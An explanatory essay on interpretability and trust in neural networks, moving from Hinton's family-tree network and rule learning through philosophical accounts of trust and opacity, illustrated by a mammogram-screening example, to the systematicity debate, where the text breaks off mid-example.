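# Whether opaque neural networks can be trusted, and what trust in AI should mean

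## How neural networks and rule systems hold knowledge

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, joined by connections of differing strength. Its designers give it examples instead of writing down what it should know, and a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, until the outputs are close to the right ones. A symbolic system, the older design in AI, works from statements that a person can read, such as "Colin's father is James", and from rules for deriving further statements. Most of the AI that people now talk about uses neural networks, including large language models, which are trained to predict text. For most of these networks, nobody can say in ordinary terms why a given input led to a given output.

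Researchers disagree about whether anyone can be right to trust an opaque neural network. Some think trust requires a system whose knowledge is stated explicitly. Others accept machine learning but would allow only models simple enough for people to follow, at least where the stakes are high. A third group thinks a good enough record in testing is sufficient, as it is for many drugs and instruments. A fourth expects that people can learn to read what networks have learned. All four groups make claims about how a network holds knowledge, and these claims are easiest to understand by looking at a very small network.

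### A network that learned two family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a network that learned the relationships in two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve members, and the two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationship words (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) give 104 facts. Each fact pairs a question, made up of a person and a relationship, with its answer. For example, the answer for "Colin" and "aunt" is Margaret and Jennifer.

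The network has 24 input units for people, one per person, and 12 for relationships, one per relationship. To ask about Colin's aunts, one switches on Colin's unit and the unit for "aunt". These inputs don't encode who resembles whom, since Colin's unit has no more in common with his sister's than with anybody else's. The person units feed a group of 6 units, and the relationship units feed another 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. If every group connects fully to the next, the network has 576 weights.

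Each unit takes the activities of the units below it, multiplies each by the weight on the connection, and adds the results to get a total x. Its activity is y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a number between 0 and 1. Training starts from small random weights. For each example, the program computes the outputs and squares their distance from the desired ones to get an error. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This method is called back-propagation, and programmers still train networks with versions of it.

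Hinton held back four facts and trained the network on the other hundred for 1,500 sweeps, after which it answered all hundred correctly. It got all four new facts right in one run and three of them in a second run that began from different random weights. Luck is a poor explanation, because an answer counted as correct only if all 24 output units fell on the right side of 0.5. Simple association is also a poor explanation, because in training the person in each test question had never appeared with the right answer but had appeared with other answers, so a method that only counted pairings would have favoured wrong answers. Still, eight test cases are very few, and the network had been trained on 96 per cent of the facts.

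To see what the network had learned, Hinton examined the connections into the six units that encode the person in the question. One unit mainly separated English from Italian. Another tracked generation, with middling activity for the middle generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network developed these categories without being given them, because they made the facts easier to encode. None of the six units encoded sex, which wasn't needed because each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units encoded the sex of the answer.

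Most of the person units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had similar patterns, and training on one family helped with the other. Because of this sharing, the network also slightly activated the counterpart in the wrong family in every test case.

Hinton interpreted only part of his network, although he shrank every weight slightly after each update to make the remaining weights easier to interpret. The paper gives a definite meaning to three of the six person units and one of the six relationship units, but to none of the twelve units in the middle.

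### Local, distributed and symbolic representation

The input layer and the layer above it hold the same people in different ways. With one unit per person, the structure of the network mirrors the structure of what it represents, and Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. One layer up, Colin is a pattern of activity over six units, and each of those units also takes part in the patterns for everybody else. That is a distributed representation. (Large networks may go further and give more features than they have dimensions overlapping directions, a hypothesis known as superposition.)

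Distributed patterns are attractive because they make generalisation automatic. When training changes the weights to store information about one person, the change also affects the network's output for people with similar patterns. This generalisation is sensible only if the patterns are similar in the right respects, and Hinton argued that training could find suitable patterns by itself.

A symbolic representation builds expressions out of separate tokens, and a token stays the same wherever it occurs. If "John hit Mary" is written as (agent John) (relation hit) (patient Mary), the token for John is the same one used in "Mary divorced John". The family-tree network has no such constant token for a person. Colin as the person in the question is a pattern near the bottom of the network, while Colin as an answer is produced by different weights near the top, and nothing in the design links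 the two. Researchers have long disputed whether networks can still reason systematically with parts and roles, but that is a separate question from whether people can read the networks.

### The same relations as rules

A program can learn rules from examples instead of getting them from a human expert. In *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, Quinlan (1990) gave the same family trees to one such program, FOIL. FOIL starts with a conclusion that has no conditions, such as "A is the aunt of B", and adds conditions one at a time, preferring those that keep many true cases and few false ones. It normally stops adding conditions when no false cases are left. It then sets aside the facts that the rule explains and starts another rule for the rest.

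FOIL got 78 of 80 test cases right over twenty random splits, each with four facts held back for testing, while Hinton's network got 7 of 8. The gap means little, because one more correct answer would have put the network ahead.

In Quinlan's notation one can write some of the family relations by hand:

```
has-wife(F, M)  ←  has-father(C, F), has-mother(C, M)
has-aunt(C, A)  ←  has-father(C, F), has-sister(F, A)
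has-aunt(C, A)  ←  has-mother(C, M), has-brother(M, U), has-wife(U, A)
```

The arrow means "if", the commas mean "and", and each capital letter stands for any person. In an example from Hinton's later lecture *Learning to predict the next word*, Colin's father is James and his mother is Victoria, so by the first rule James's wife is Victoria.

Anyone who reads that rule can see that it depends on parents being married to each other, as they are in these two families. The network may well depend on the same regularity, but there is no one place in its weights where a reader could find it and object to it.

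Rule systems and neural networks also differ in how they are corrected. If somebody had written only the first aunt rule, the system would list Jennifer, the sister of Colin's father, as his aunt but omit Margaret, who married his mother's brother. Adding one line would fix this without affecting any other relations except those whose own rules mention aunts. Correcting the network requires further training, which changes weights that are also used for other facts. Because facts share weights, learning one can help the network with another, but correcting one can also damage others, so whoever makes the correction has to test everything again.

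The rules can also be used to answer questions that nobody planned for. Given the family facts, a standard logic program can use the aunt rules backwards to find everyone whose aunt is Margaret. It can also apply them to a newcomer as soon as someone enters the newcomer's parents. Hinton's network accepts only a person and a relationship as input, and it has no input unit for a newcomer. Some of these limits come from the particular design. Hinton would have preferred a network that could fill in any one missing term, but he chose the smaller one because it learned faster.

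A readable rule can still be wrong. FOIL was given four toy structures, two of them arches, and learned that blocks A, B and C form an arch if B stands to the left of C, B supports A, and B and C do not touch. The rule does not require C to support anything. None of the examples had a lintel resting on one side only, so FOIL did not need that condition to tell the arches from the other structures. Because the rule is readable, a person can spot the gap before a lopsided structure turns up. This takes a few seconds when a rule has three conditions, but in a system with a hundred thousand rules the gap might never be noticed.

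### Explicit and implicit as a matter of degree

Broadly, rule systems hold knowledge explicitly and neural networks hold it implicitly. Explicit knowledge consists of stated facts or rules that one can inspect, correct and use one by one, while implicit knowledge shows in what a system does without being stated anywhere in it. This distinction describes the two extremes fairly well but fits the cases between them less neatly.

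Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed measuring how explicit information is by how much computation a given reader needs to extract it. The numeral "5" and the expression "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most people have to calculate to get it from the second, unlike someone who has memorised the powers of five. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) keeps the idea of a continuous scale but restores a requirement on how the information is structured.

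The fact that Jennifer is Colin's aunt is fully explicit if a system stores it as a sentence, and one inference away if the system stores only the aunt rule and the facts about Colin's father. A computer can get the fact out of Hinton's network in a single quick pass, but a person with a printout of the weights would have to do hundreds of multiplications. The network's knowledge is therefore fairly explicit for the computer but deeply implicit for the person, who has to decide whether to trust the answer.

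Some features are explicit in the trained network but only implicit in the facts it learned from, which is how Hinton described the effect of learning. The 104 facts never mention generations, for example, but the network has a unit for them. Hinton was more cautious about claiming that the examples implicitly contain the right way to generalise beyond them, because that would require a theory of how a set of examples ought to be generalised, and he knew of none. He could offer only sensible results in particular domains.

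People also hold a good deal of knowledge implicitly. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this knowledge tacit and observed that we usually know more than we can put into words. A cook can flip an egg by the feel of the spatula without being able to describe the feel. We therefore can't deny that networks have knowledge just because it can't be stated, but this doesn't show that their implicit knowledge deserves the confidence people place in a practised cook.

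### Opacity

Discussions of opacity usually start from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind simulations with too many steps for a human to check. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies the idea to large language models and describes this kind of opacity as one of their design features.

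On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity also comes in degrees, so a process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or less opaque after a year of study. Calling a network "uninterpretable" can therefore mean either that nobody has interpreted it so far or that no human could, whatever the method. Better methods might solve the first problem, much as Hinton's inspection did for a few of his units. The first does not establish the second, though writers often conflate them. Alvarado (2021), however, argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limits.

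Humphreys' definition is hard to apply to a neural network because it is unclear which elements are relevant. If they are the weights, anyone who holds the network's files can look up every one. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that networks are fully transparent in this mathematical sense. But people generally can't translate the mathematics into the terms of the subject matter and say what a given part contributes to a judgement about a tumour or a loan. *Opacity thought through* makes this kind of understanding part of the definition. It counts a method as opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise, so knowing every weight would do little to make a network transparent.

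Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that nothing about the procedure for training a neural network is mysterious, and that students in a first course often program it themselves. So a developer can know a network's architecture, its training rule and all its weights without knowing what the weights compute.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel separated three things one might know about a computation: how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code realises it, and how the program actually ran, on which hardware and with which data (summarised in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). For Hinton's network, the first would be the method by which it gets from "Colin" and "aunt" to two names. The second would be how the weights carry out that method. The third would include the random starting weights, which distinguished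 the run that scored four from the run that scored three.

Duede and Davey use a computer proof to show that we can understand a computation at one level but not at another. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A computer had spent more than a month checking 1,834 cases for the proof, and no human can go through those steps. But Appel and Haken knew the method and how their code implemented it; the machine did what they would have done by hand, only faster. If a network trained on example graphs gave the same verdict on all 1,834 cases in a minute, its computation would also be too long for a person to go through. We could tell which case it was processing at any moment, but not what method it was using.

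Some opacity is unrelated to how a model holds knowledge. Doboszewski and Elder note that a model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because the user lacks technical training. Those obstacles affect only some people. Disclosure or teaching can remove them, but neither would reveal what the twelve central units in Hinton's network do.

### Five terms for judging a system

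Arguments about trust rely on a handful of properties that are easy to run together.

- Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on some stated set of cases.
- Calibration is the match between confidence and success, so that of the answers a system gives with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent turn out right.
- Robustness is keeping performance up when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because an adversary has designed the change.
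- Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups, and there are several competing ways to measure it.
- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs.

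## What trust means when its object is a machine

A hospital may know how accurate and robust a neural network is and still have to decide whether to trust it. Philosophers disagree about what trusting it would mean, and some deny that a machine is the kind of thing people can trust.

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen women for breast cancer. A company trained the network on old mammograms and the women's later diagnoses. The network gives each new image a score. If the score is above a threshold, a radiologist examines the image. Otherwise, the woman gets a letter saying the screening found nothing. Nobody at the company or the hospital can say in medical terms why a particular image got its score. If the network misses a tumour, the woman may not find out until it has grown.

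### Trust and reliance

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. Someone who trusts another person accepts being vulnerable to that person's ill will or indifference, without expecting either.

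People can still rely on others after they stop trusting them. After somebody has poisoned food in the local shop, people may have to keep shopping there. They no longer trust their fellow customers, but they can rely on those customers' fear of the new security guards.

Baier also thought that trust usually has three terms: the person who trusts, the person she trusts, and something she values and leaves in that person's care. The trusted person has limited discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple exceeds that discretion, even if he means well.

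The woman in our example trusts the hospital with her health. The radiologist has discretion, for instance over whether to call her back about a doubtful shadow, and can use it with or without concern for her. The network has no good or ill will, so on Baier's account nobody can trust it. If it misses a tumour, the woman may well have been betrayed, but only if a person is behind the betrayal. For example, the company may have hidden a bad trial, or the hospital may have raised the threshold for flagging scans to save money.

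Few philosophers still put so much weight on good will. As Onora O'Neill pointed out, a patient can trust a doctor simply to be professional, without expecting the doctor to feel anything for her. Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment, arguing that to trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates this with someone who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might rely on the leftovers, but nobody promised her any, so she has no grounds to feel betrayed when there are none.

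Hawley's account suits a modern hospital better than Baier's. A radiologist who will never meet the woman has still committed to examining the image properly. The network has made no commitment, but the company may have made several, such as that the network will find nine in ten cancers on images from certain scanners. If the hospital uses the network with a scanner the company excluded, the company has broken no commitment, and the woman's complaint is against the hospital.

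### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and they feel more than disappointment when one fails. Baier would say they are using the word loosely, but Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, takes them literally. For him, to trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. Most people trust the ground this way. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes still has to rely on the ground, but tests each foothold and so does not trust it. Trust of this kind is a disposition not to ask questions, and it comes in degrees.

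Nguyen also has an explanation for the sense of betrayal. When we stop questioning a thing, we make it part of how we think and act, so its failure feels like the failure of our own memory or hands. He does not claim that a rope wrongs anybody, and he does not want to replace accounts like Hawley's, which he thinks describe another form of trust.

On this account, the hospital's staff can trust the network. In the first weeks, a careful radiologist might recheck some of the images the network has cleared. She relies on the network but does not yet trust it. A year later, she no longer thinks to check. She has come to trust the network, perhaps because her checks kept finding no mistakes, or perhaps because she had less time to check.

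Nguyen describes an attitude but leaves open whether the radiologist should have it. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, distinguishes whether a person can feel trust toward an instrument from whether a responsible person is entitled to rely on that feeling. The second question is the one that matters when other people will suffer the consequences of a mistake.

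### The case for trusting only people

According to Koskinen, the accepted view among epistemologists is that objects cannot properly be trusted. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers and builders responsible for it. On this view, trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, and only someone who can take responsibility for what they do can betray anyone. Neither a bridge nor a neural network can take responsibility, so we can at most rely on them.

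Mark Ryan and Joanna Bryson have applied this kind of argument to AI. Ryan argued in 2020 that AI lacks the emotions and responsibility that trust requires, so what people call trust in AI is really reliance. Bryson emphasizes that people make AI systems and that institutions should hold those people accountable.

The choice of word has some practical importance, as the threshold in our example shows. With a low threshold, the hospital finds more tumours but also calls back more healthy women, some of whom will have unnecessary biopsies. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms, but the hospital then misses more cancers. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one tumour. That is a moral decision, for which the person can give good or bad reasons, and saying only that "the network is trustworthy" leaves that person out.

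Nguyen has two objections to placing all the trust in the makers. First, climbers deciding whether to use an old rope want to know whether it is still sound after years of falls and sunlight, not what the manufacturer intended. Likewise, an honest company could have sold the hospital a network that has become unreliable since the hospital bought new scanners. Second, he points out that some machine-learning systems are beyond their makers' understanding, so trust in the makers cannot account for all of our trust in the system.

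It is also unclear whom the hospital would be trusting. The maker is usually a company, and Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, reports that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If she was right, the hospital can trust particular engineers and managers, but it may have the same kind of attitude to the company as to the network.

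I think the reliance-only view is right about whom the woman should hold responsible, but it is incomplete as a guide to using the score. The radiologist reading an image needs to know how much weight to give the score, and the company's good character is only part of the answer.

### Trustworthiness without good will

Some philosophers propose standards of trustworthiness for machines that don't require a conscience. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp base the trustworthiness of AI on function. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) summarises their view as holding that a system is trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to fulfil the obligations that come with its function. Biological functions set a similar kind of standard. A heart that pumps too little blood is failing at its function, though nobody blames it.

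The network's function is to pick out mammograms that show signs of cancer. Having a strong disposition to do this takes more than a good record, since a network might have done well so far only because the first thousand women had easy cases. The network's function also determines which failures count against it, so being unable to read a chest X-ray is not a defect.

But a network's function depends on people's purposes, which can differ. Perhaps the company designed the network to sort the queue so that radiologists would see the most suspicious images first, while a hospital lets it send out letters. It may be trustworthy for sorting and untrustworthy for sending letters. A follower of Baier will add that kitchen scales have a function too, and that all this is just reliability by another name. That seems a fair objection to the word "trust", but we still need to specify the network's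 function to say what it is reliable at.

Alvarado has argued that if AI deserves any trust, it is purely epistemic trust, the kind we give to sources of knowledge. On this view, the radiologist can treat the score as evidence about a tumour, much as she treats a blood test, but she has no reason to treat it as advice on whether the woman would want a biopsy. It is hard to say what epistemic trust adds to the belief that a source is usually right.

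One answer is that the user must be able to tell when to believe the source. Karnatak and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough, because an accurate system can still report too much confidence or give users no way to check and challenge its output. Their argument is mainly about systems that generate text, but it includes classifiers whose outputs people treat as evidence. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues likewise call for falsifiability as well as demonstrable competence. Both papers leave aside whether the systems really know or believe anything. For the mammogram network, meeting these demands would require at least a warning when an image is unlike its training images, and a way for the radiologist to overrule the network.

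Ordinary usage does not settle the argument between these views and Baier's. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that much of the debate, including Ryan's paper, oversimplifies trust. He draws on empirical work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that everyday words for trust fall into two groups, performance trust (being reliable and capable) and moral trust (being sincere and ethical). People mostly want performance from machines, but Wood gives a military example in which that is not enough. A targeting system may hit enemy vehicles very reliably without accounting for the civilians beside them. A second system that holds fire when civilians are near hits fewer vehicles but may be the better one. Wood concludes that nobody should rate the two systems on a single scale of trustworthiness.

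### A definition built for machines

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, turned some of this philosophy into definitions that an experimenter could use. They start from vulnerability, holding that a person trusts a system only if she depends on it and thinks that doing so could lead to an outcome she regards as bad. A radiologist who has already examined the image and is sure of her answer has nothing at stake in the score. For the same reason, a study that asks volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

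The contract is the behaviour that the person expects the system to maintain. Jacovi and colleagues insist on making it explicit, though it need not be a legal document. The network's contract might be to find nine cancers in ten, to do equally well for women with dense breast tissue, or to keep the images private. A person can reasonably trust the network to do one of these and not the others, and each requires different evidence.

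A contract also has to specify the circumstances it covers. In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) describes lending his car to a friend who had passed a driving test in a quiet suburb. The friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns still trusts him to drive, but only in the suburb. Similarly, a mammogram network that has proved reliable on one hospital's scanners and patients has earned trust only under those conditions.

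A system is trustworthy to a contract C if it is capable of keeping C. A person trusts the system to C if she perceives it as trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the causal condition with a well-designed screen. Good screens and good models often go together, because a company with a large budget can pay for both, but the screen does not make the model better. A doctor who trusts a model because of its screen would trust it just as much if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be excellent. Distrust can be warranted or unwarranted in the same way, and a hospital should want its staff to have warranted distrust of whatever the network does badly.

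Researchers can therefore test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted. They first measure how much people trust it. Then they change its real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it or secretly replacing it with something that is always right, and measure trust again. The more people's trust has changed, the more of it was warranted.

### Where the manipulation test goes wrong

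The definition behind the test counts trust as warranted if it is theoretically possible to alter the system's capability in a way that changes the trust. Almost any trust meets this condition, because hardly any would survive a spectacular failure. Even the doctor who likes the screen would lose faith if the network began clearing women with obvious tumours. Her trust therefore counts as warranted, although it is the standard example of unwarranted trust.

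The important question is whether a radiologist's trust in a network would respond to a decline that is harmful but not obvious. Suppose a hospital screens 5,000 women a year, 30 of whom have cancer. A network that finds 90 per cent of the cancers misses three, and one that finds 80 per cent misses six. The three additional cancers may come to light years later and in different clinics, without changing anyone's trust. An experimenter who tests for warranted trust by handicapping the network will therefore find a lot of it if the handicap is severe but little if it is slight, even among the same radiologists.

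The direction of the change matters too. Suppose a new version of the network detects tumours too faint for the radiologist to see, and she mistakes the extra alerts for false alarms and trusts it less. Her trust has fallen because the network became more trustworthy, yet she would pass a test that checked only whether her trust changed when the network's trustworthiness did.

Timing can cause the opposite error, in which well-founded trust fails the three-step test. Suppose a radiologist trusts the network because of a large, careful trial last spring. If an experimenter secretly weakens the network today, the radiologist's trust will be the same tomorrow, so by the test it would be unwarranted. Yet the trial was a good reason for trust, because it would have shown if the network was weak in the spring. The definition can allow for this if the imagined change comes before the trial, but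 the experiment as described only detects trust that comes from watching the network now.

A case with a backup cause is harder to repair. Suppose the hospital's director had a sales presentation ready to win the radiologist over if the trial went badly. The trial went well, so the radiologist never saw it. Her trust rests on the trial, but a worse network would not have changed it, because the presentation would have persuaded her instead. Philosophers of causation know this pattern well, and it causes trouble for any test that identifies a cause by what would have happened without it.

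One solution is to look at how the person came to trust the system. Karnatak and colleagues describe an account by Ferrario on which a user's confidence in a system is justified if it comes from a reliable process of assessment, one that tends to bring perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness. A careful trial is such a process, unlike a sales presentation, so the account gives the right verdict on both of the last two radiologists. But somebody must now show that the assessment is reliable, and for which kinds of system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" even more broadly, for trust that is justified, well-grounded or merely plausible. This report keeps the causal sense, but adds that trust should rise and fall with trustworthiness across the failures that would do harm.

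### Reasoning and track record

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways a system's trustworthiness can lead people to trust it. Intrinsic trust comes from how the system reaches its outputs, and extrinsic trust from how it behaves when people evaluate it. Similarly, we may trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her advice, or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. People who want explicit knowledge, simple models or better ways of interpreting networks are mostly looking for intrinsic trust, while those who would settle for testing are looking for extrinsic trust.

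Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the system's actual reasoning and that this reasoning match her prior ideas of what good reasoning on the task looks like. A radiologist, for example, expects a judgement about cancer to depend on things like ragged edges and clusters of calcium specks, not on the hospital's label in the corner of the image. Most patients have no such expectations, so they could not have intrinsic trust in even a very simple model.

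If the network has found a real sign of cancer that radiologists don't know about, it will fail the matching condition in the cases where it could help them most.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that there may also not be enough time to reach understanding. In their model, an explainer knows N concepts, including the one that needs explaining, and shares K of the others with the listener. To explain the new concept, the explainer has to find a shared one and build a path from it. If every concept connects to every other and the explainer tries them one by one, the expected number of attempts is N/(K + 1). With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 attempts if 9 are shared and 10 if 99 are shared. Each failure also suggests that the explainer and listener share fewer concepts than they hoped, so it can be rational to give up before finding a connection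 that exists.

Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust because explanation has failed. They regard this trust as a poor substitute, since it leaves the listener unable to apply or adapt what she was told. The model is pessimistic in assuming that the explainer has no idea which concepts the listener shares, whereas a radiologist can tell the explainer what she already knows. But a doctor in a ten-minute consultation, with a queue outside, is fairly close to the situation the model describes.

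Extrinsic trust requires a trustworthy evaluation as well as a trustworthy system. Jacovi and colleagues list three sources for it: expert opinion, data from actual use, and sets of test cases with known answers. Data from use are the most realistic, but nobody controls what they contain. In our hospital they are also badly incomplete, because a woman with a low score gets no further examination and the hospital learns of a missed cancer late or never. Test sets can be designed to check a particular contract, such as performance on dense tissue, but they are good evidence only if they resemble future cases and the measure of success captures the contract.

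### The chain of people

Few of the women who get a letter will ever see a test result. They trust the radiologist, who trusts the hospital's specialists, who trust a published trial. Jacovi and colleagues regard this as trust between people, and hold that their notion of warrant is ill-defined for it. A person who is able and willing to do something can still fail through bad luck, such as catching a cold, which makes it hard to say whether she was trustworthy.

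I don't find this reason very convincing, since a power cut can stop a capable network too. The causal question also seems to make sense for people. For example, we can ask whether the hospital would have trusted the company less if the company had been careless. If the question does make sense for people, we can ask about warrant at every link of the chain, though the answers are harder to get because companies and their staff know that others are watching them.

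Koskinen's argument concerns these chains in science. Researchers now depend on far more work than any of them could check, and they often lack the expertise to check it at all. A widely held view in the philosophy of science, which she calls the necessary trust view, is that scientists cope with this by trusting other people who can answer for what they did. Researchers also document their work so that others can examine it later, and reviewers criticise it. These controls reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because someone has to trust the reviewers too.

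A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but she can trust its designers, who do know and who take responsibility for it. With an AI system that is essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense, nobody has this knowledge. The user still depends on the system, but there is no one who both understands it and can answer for it. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how science can depend on such systems.

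She considers the main alternatives, starting with computational reliabilism, which would justify relying on a system by showing that it consistently gives reliable results. She grants that this describes current practice well, but it leaves out responsibility. Other philosophers treat a researcher and an instrument as one extended agent, with the human answering for both. Some of them require that the researcher be able to monitor the instrument, which is impossible if it is opaque. Without that requirement, the researcher is taking responsibility for something she does not understand.

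Suppose a research team uses the mammogram network to go through 100,000 old images and reports that a certain kind of tumour has become more common. A critic asks whether the tumours have changed or the network is reacting to newer scanners. If people had read the images, the team could ask them what they looked for. The team and the company can run more tests on the network, but neither can say what in the images it responded to.

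The break in the chain is real, but it seems to me smaller than Koskinen's title suggests. She notes that researchers' own thinking is not fully transparent to them, and that science has ways of coping with this. People at the company can still answer for which images they trained the network on, how they tested it, what they told the hospital, and whether they should have sold it at all. Nobody can answer for how the network got from the image to the score, or for any trade-offs that training built into it without anyone choosing them. For instance, the network may have become better on common tumours but worse on rare ones. Koskinen is right that when a person makes such a trade-off, we can ask them to defend it.

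### What an audit could restore

An independent audit adds people to the chain. An auditor can examine the company's records and confirm that no test images were used in training, that the hospital is using the same network that went through the trial, and that a named person approved the threshold. She can run the network on images that the company has never seen. Most importantly, she can sign a statement of her findings, and others can hold her to it. In Hawley's terms, she has made a commitment, so there is again somebody to trust.

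The audit does not make the network less opaque. An auditor can vouch that it missed eight cancers in a hundred, but she still can't tell a particular woman why it cleared her. Her findings cover only the cases she tried and the version she examined, so an update the following week may leave the hospital with a certificate for a system it no longer uses. The women also now have to trust the auditor, and the old questions apply to her too, such as who pays her and what happens to her if she is wrong.

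It also matters whether a law requires the audit or the company has merely promised it. A company can withdraw its promise when the results look bad, so the hospital has to trust the company before the audit can help. A legal duty with penalties avoids this problem, but on Baier's account the result is not trust. A company that behaves well because it fears a fine is like the shoppers who fear the security guards, and the hospital is relying on that fear. Hawley's account allows for trust here, because a legal duty can be a commitment whatever the company's motive for keeping it. A woman waiting for her letter might reasonably not care which account is right, as long as the fear reliably makes the company behave well.

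Laws and official guidance have done little to clarify the trust they are meant to secure. Wood complains that the European Union's AI Act uses the term "trustworthy AI" without analysing what it means to trust an AI system. The 2019 guidelines behind the Act use a borrowed definition of trust that includes beliefs about benevolence and integrity. An auditor could look for benevolence and integrity in a company's conduct, but would have nowhere to look for them in a neural network.

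### Disputes about words and disputes about evidence

Some of these disagreements are largely verbal. Jacovi and colleagues speak of trust in AI rather than reliance because people attribute intentions to AI systems. On this usage, a radiologist who thinks of the network as a colleague trusts it, while one who thinks of it as an instrument relies on it, even if they use it in the same way. Both need to know how many cancers it misses and on which kinds of image. Much of the argument between Baier's followers and Simion and Kelp is also verbal. They disagree about whether a machine can be trustworthy or only reliable, but they would tell the hospital to look for nearly the same facts about it.

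Other disagreements change what the hospital has to find out. If the danger is the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes, the hospital has to observe whether its staff still check anything, as well as collect figures about the network. If warrant depends on what causes trust, someone has to vary the network's quality and see whether the radiologists notice. If the contract includes the balance between missed tumours and false alarms, the hospital needs to know who set the threshold and why, which accuracy tests won't show.

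The most consequential disagreement is over what it takes to answer for a system. If standing behind good tests is enough, a thorough audit and an honest company may give the women adequate grounds for trust, and the network can stay opaque. If answering for the network means explaining how it reaches its scores, more testing will not help, and the hospital would need a different kind of system or a way to interpret the one it has.

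## The case for explicit knowledge and checkable reasoning

Some researchers would give the hospital a symbolic system, which can show every step from its stated facts and rules to its answer. If such a system cleared a woman's mammogram, a radiologist could read the reasons and object to any of them. Supporters of this view argue that neural networks lack the structure that reasoning needs. They also argue that nobody should depend on a conclusion without being able to inspect its grounds, however capable the system that produced it. A network that reasoned perfectly would disprove only the first claim.

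### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case about structure in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), when "connectionism" was the usual name for neural-network research. They started from the observation that nobody can understand "John loves the girl" and yet be unable to understand "The girl loves John". Such abilities come in families, and Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

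1. Human thought is systematic.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A system that builds thoughts from reusable parts, and processes them according to how the parts are arranged, explains it. Whatever lets the system form one thought about John and the girl also lets it form the other.
4. A network whose states lack such parts does not explain it, because a designer could just as easily wire up a network that had one thought without the other.
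5. A network therefore either has the parts, in which case it is one way of building a symbol system, or is the wrong kind of theory of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about human minds also matters for trust in machines. If a system applies one rule to every pair of people, checking the rule covers every pair. But if it can handle "John loves the girl" without being able to handle "the girl loves John", a correct answer about the first is weak evidence that it will get the second right.

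The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that distributed patterns can have parts as well. He set out his method in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990). It gives each person a list of numbers and each role, such as lover or beloved, another list. It then multiplies every number in a person's list by every number in the role's list, and adds up the resulting grids. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the lover role is (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved role is (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the verb, "John loves the girl" becomes:

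```
John × lover      girl × beloved      sum
0.6   0.8         2.4   −1.8          3   −1
1.2   1.6    +    0.8   −0.6     =    2    1
```

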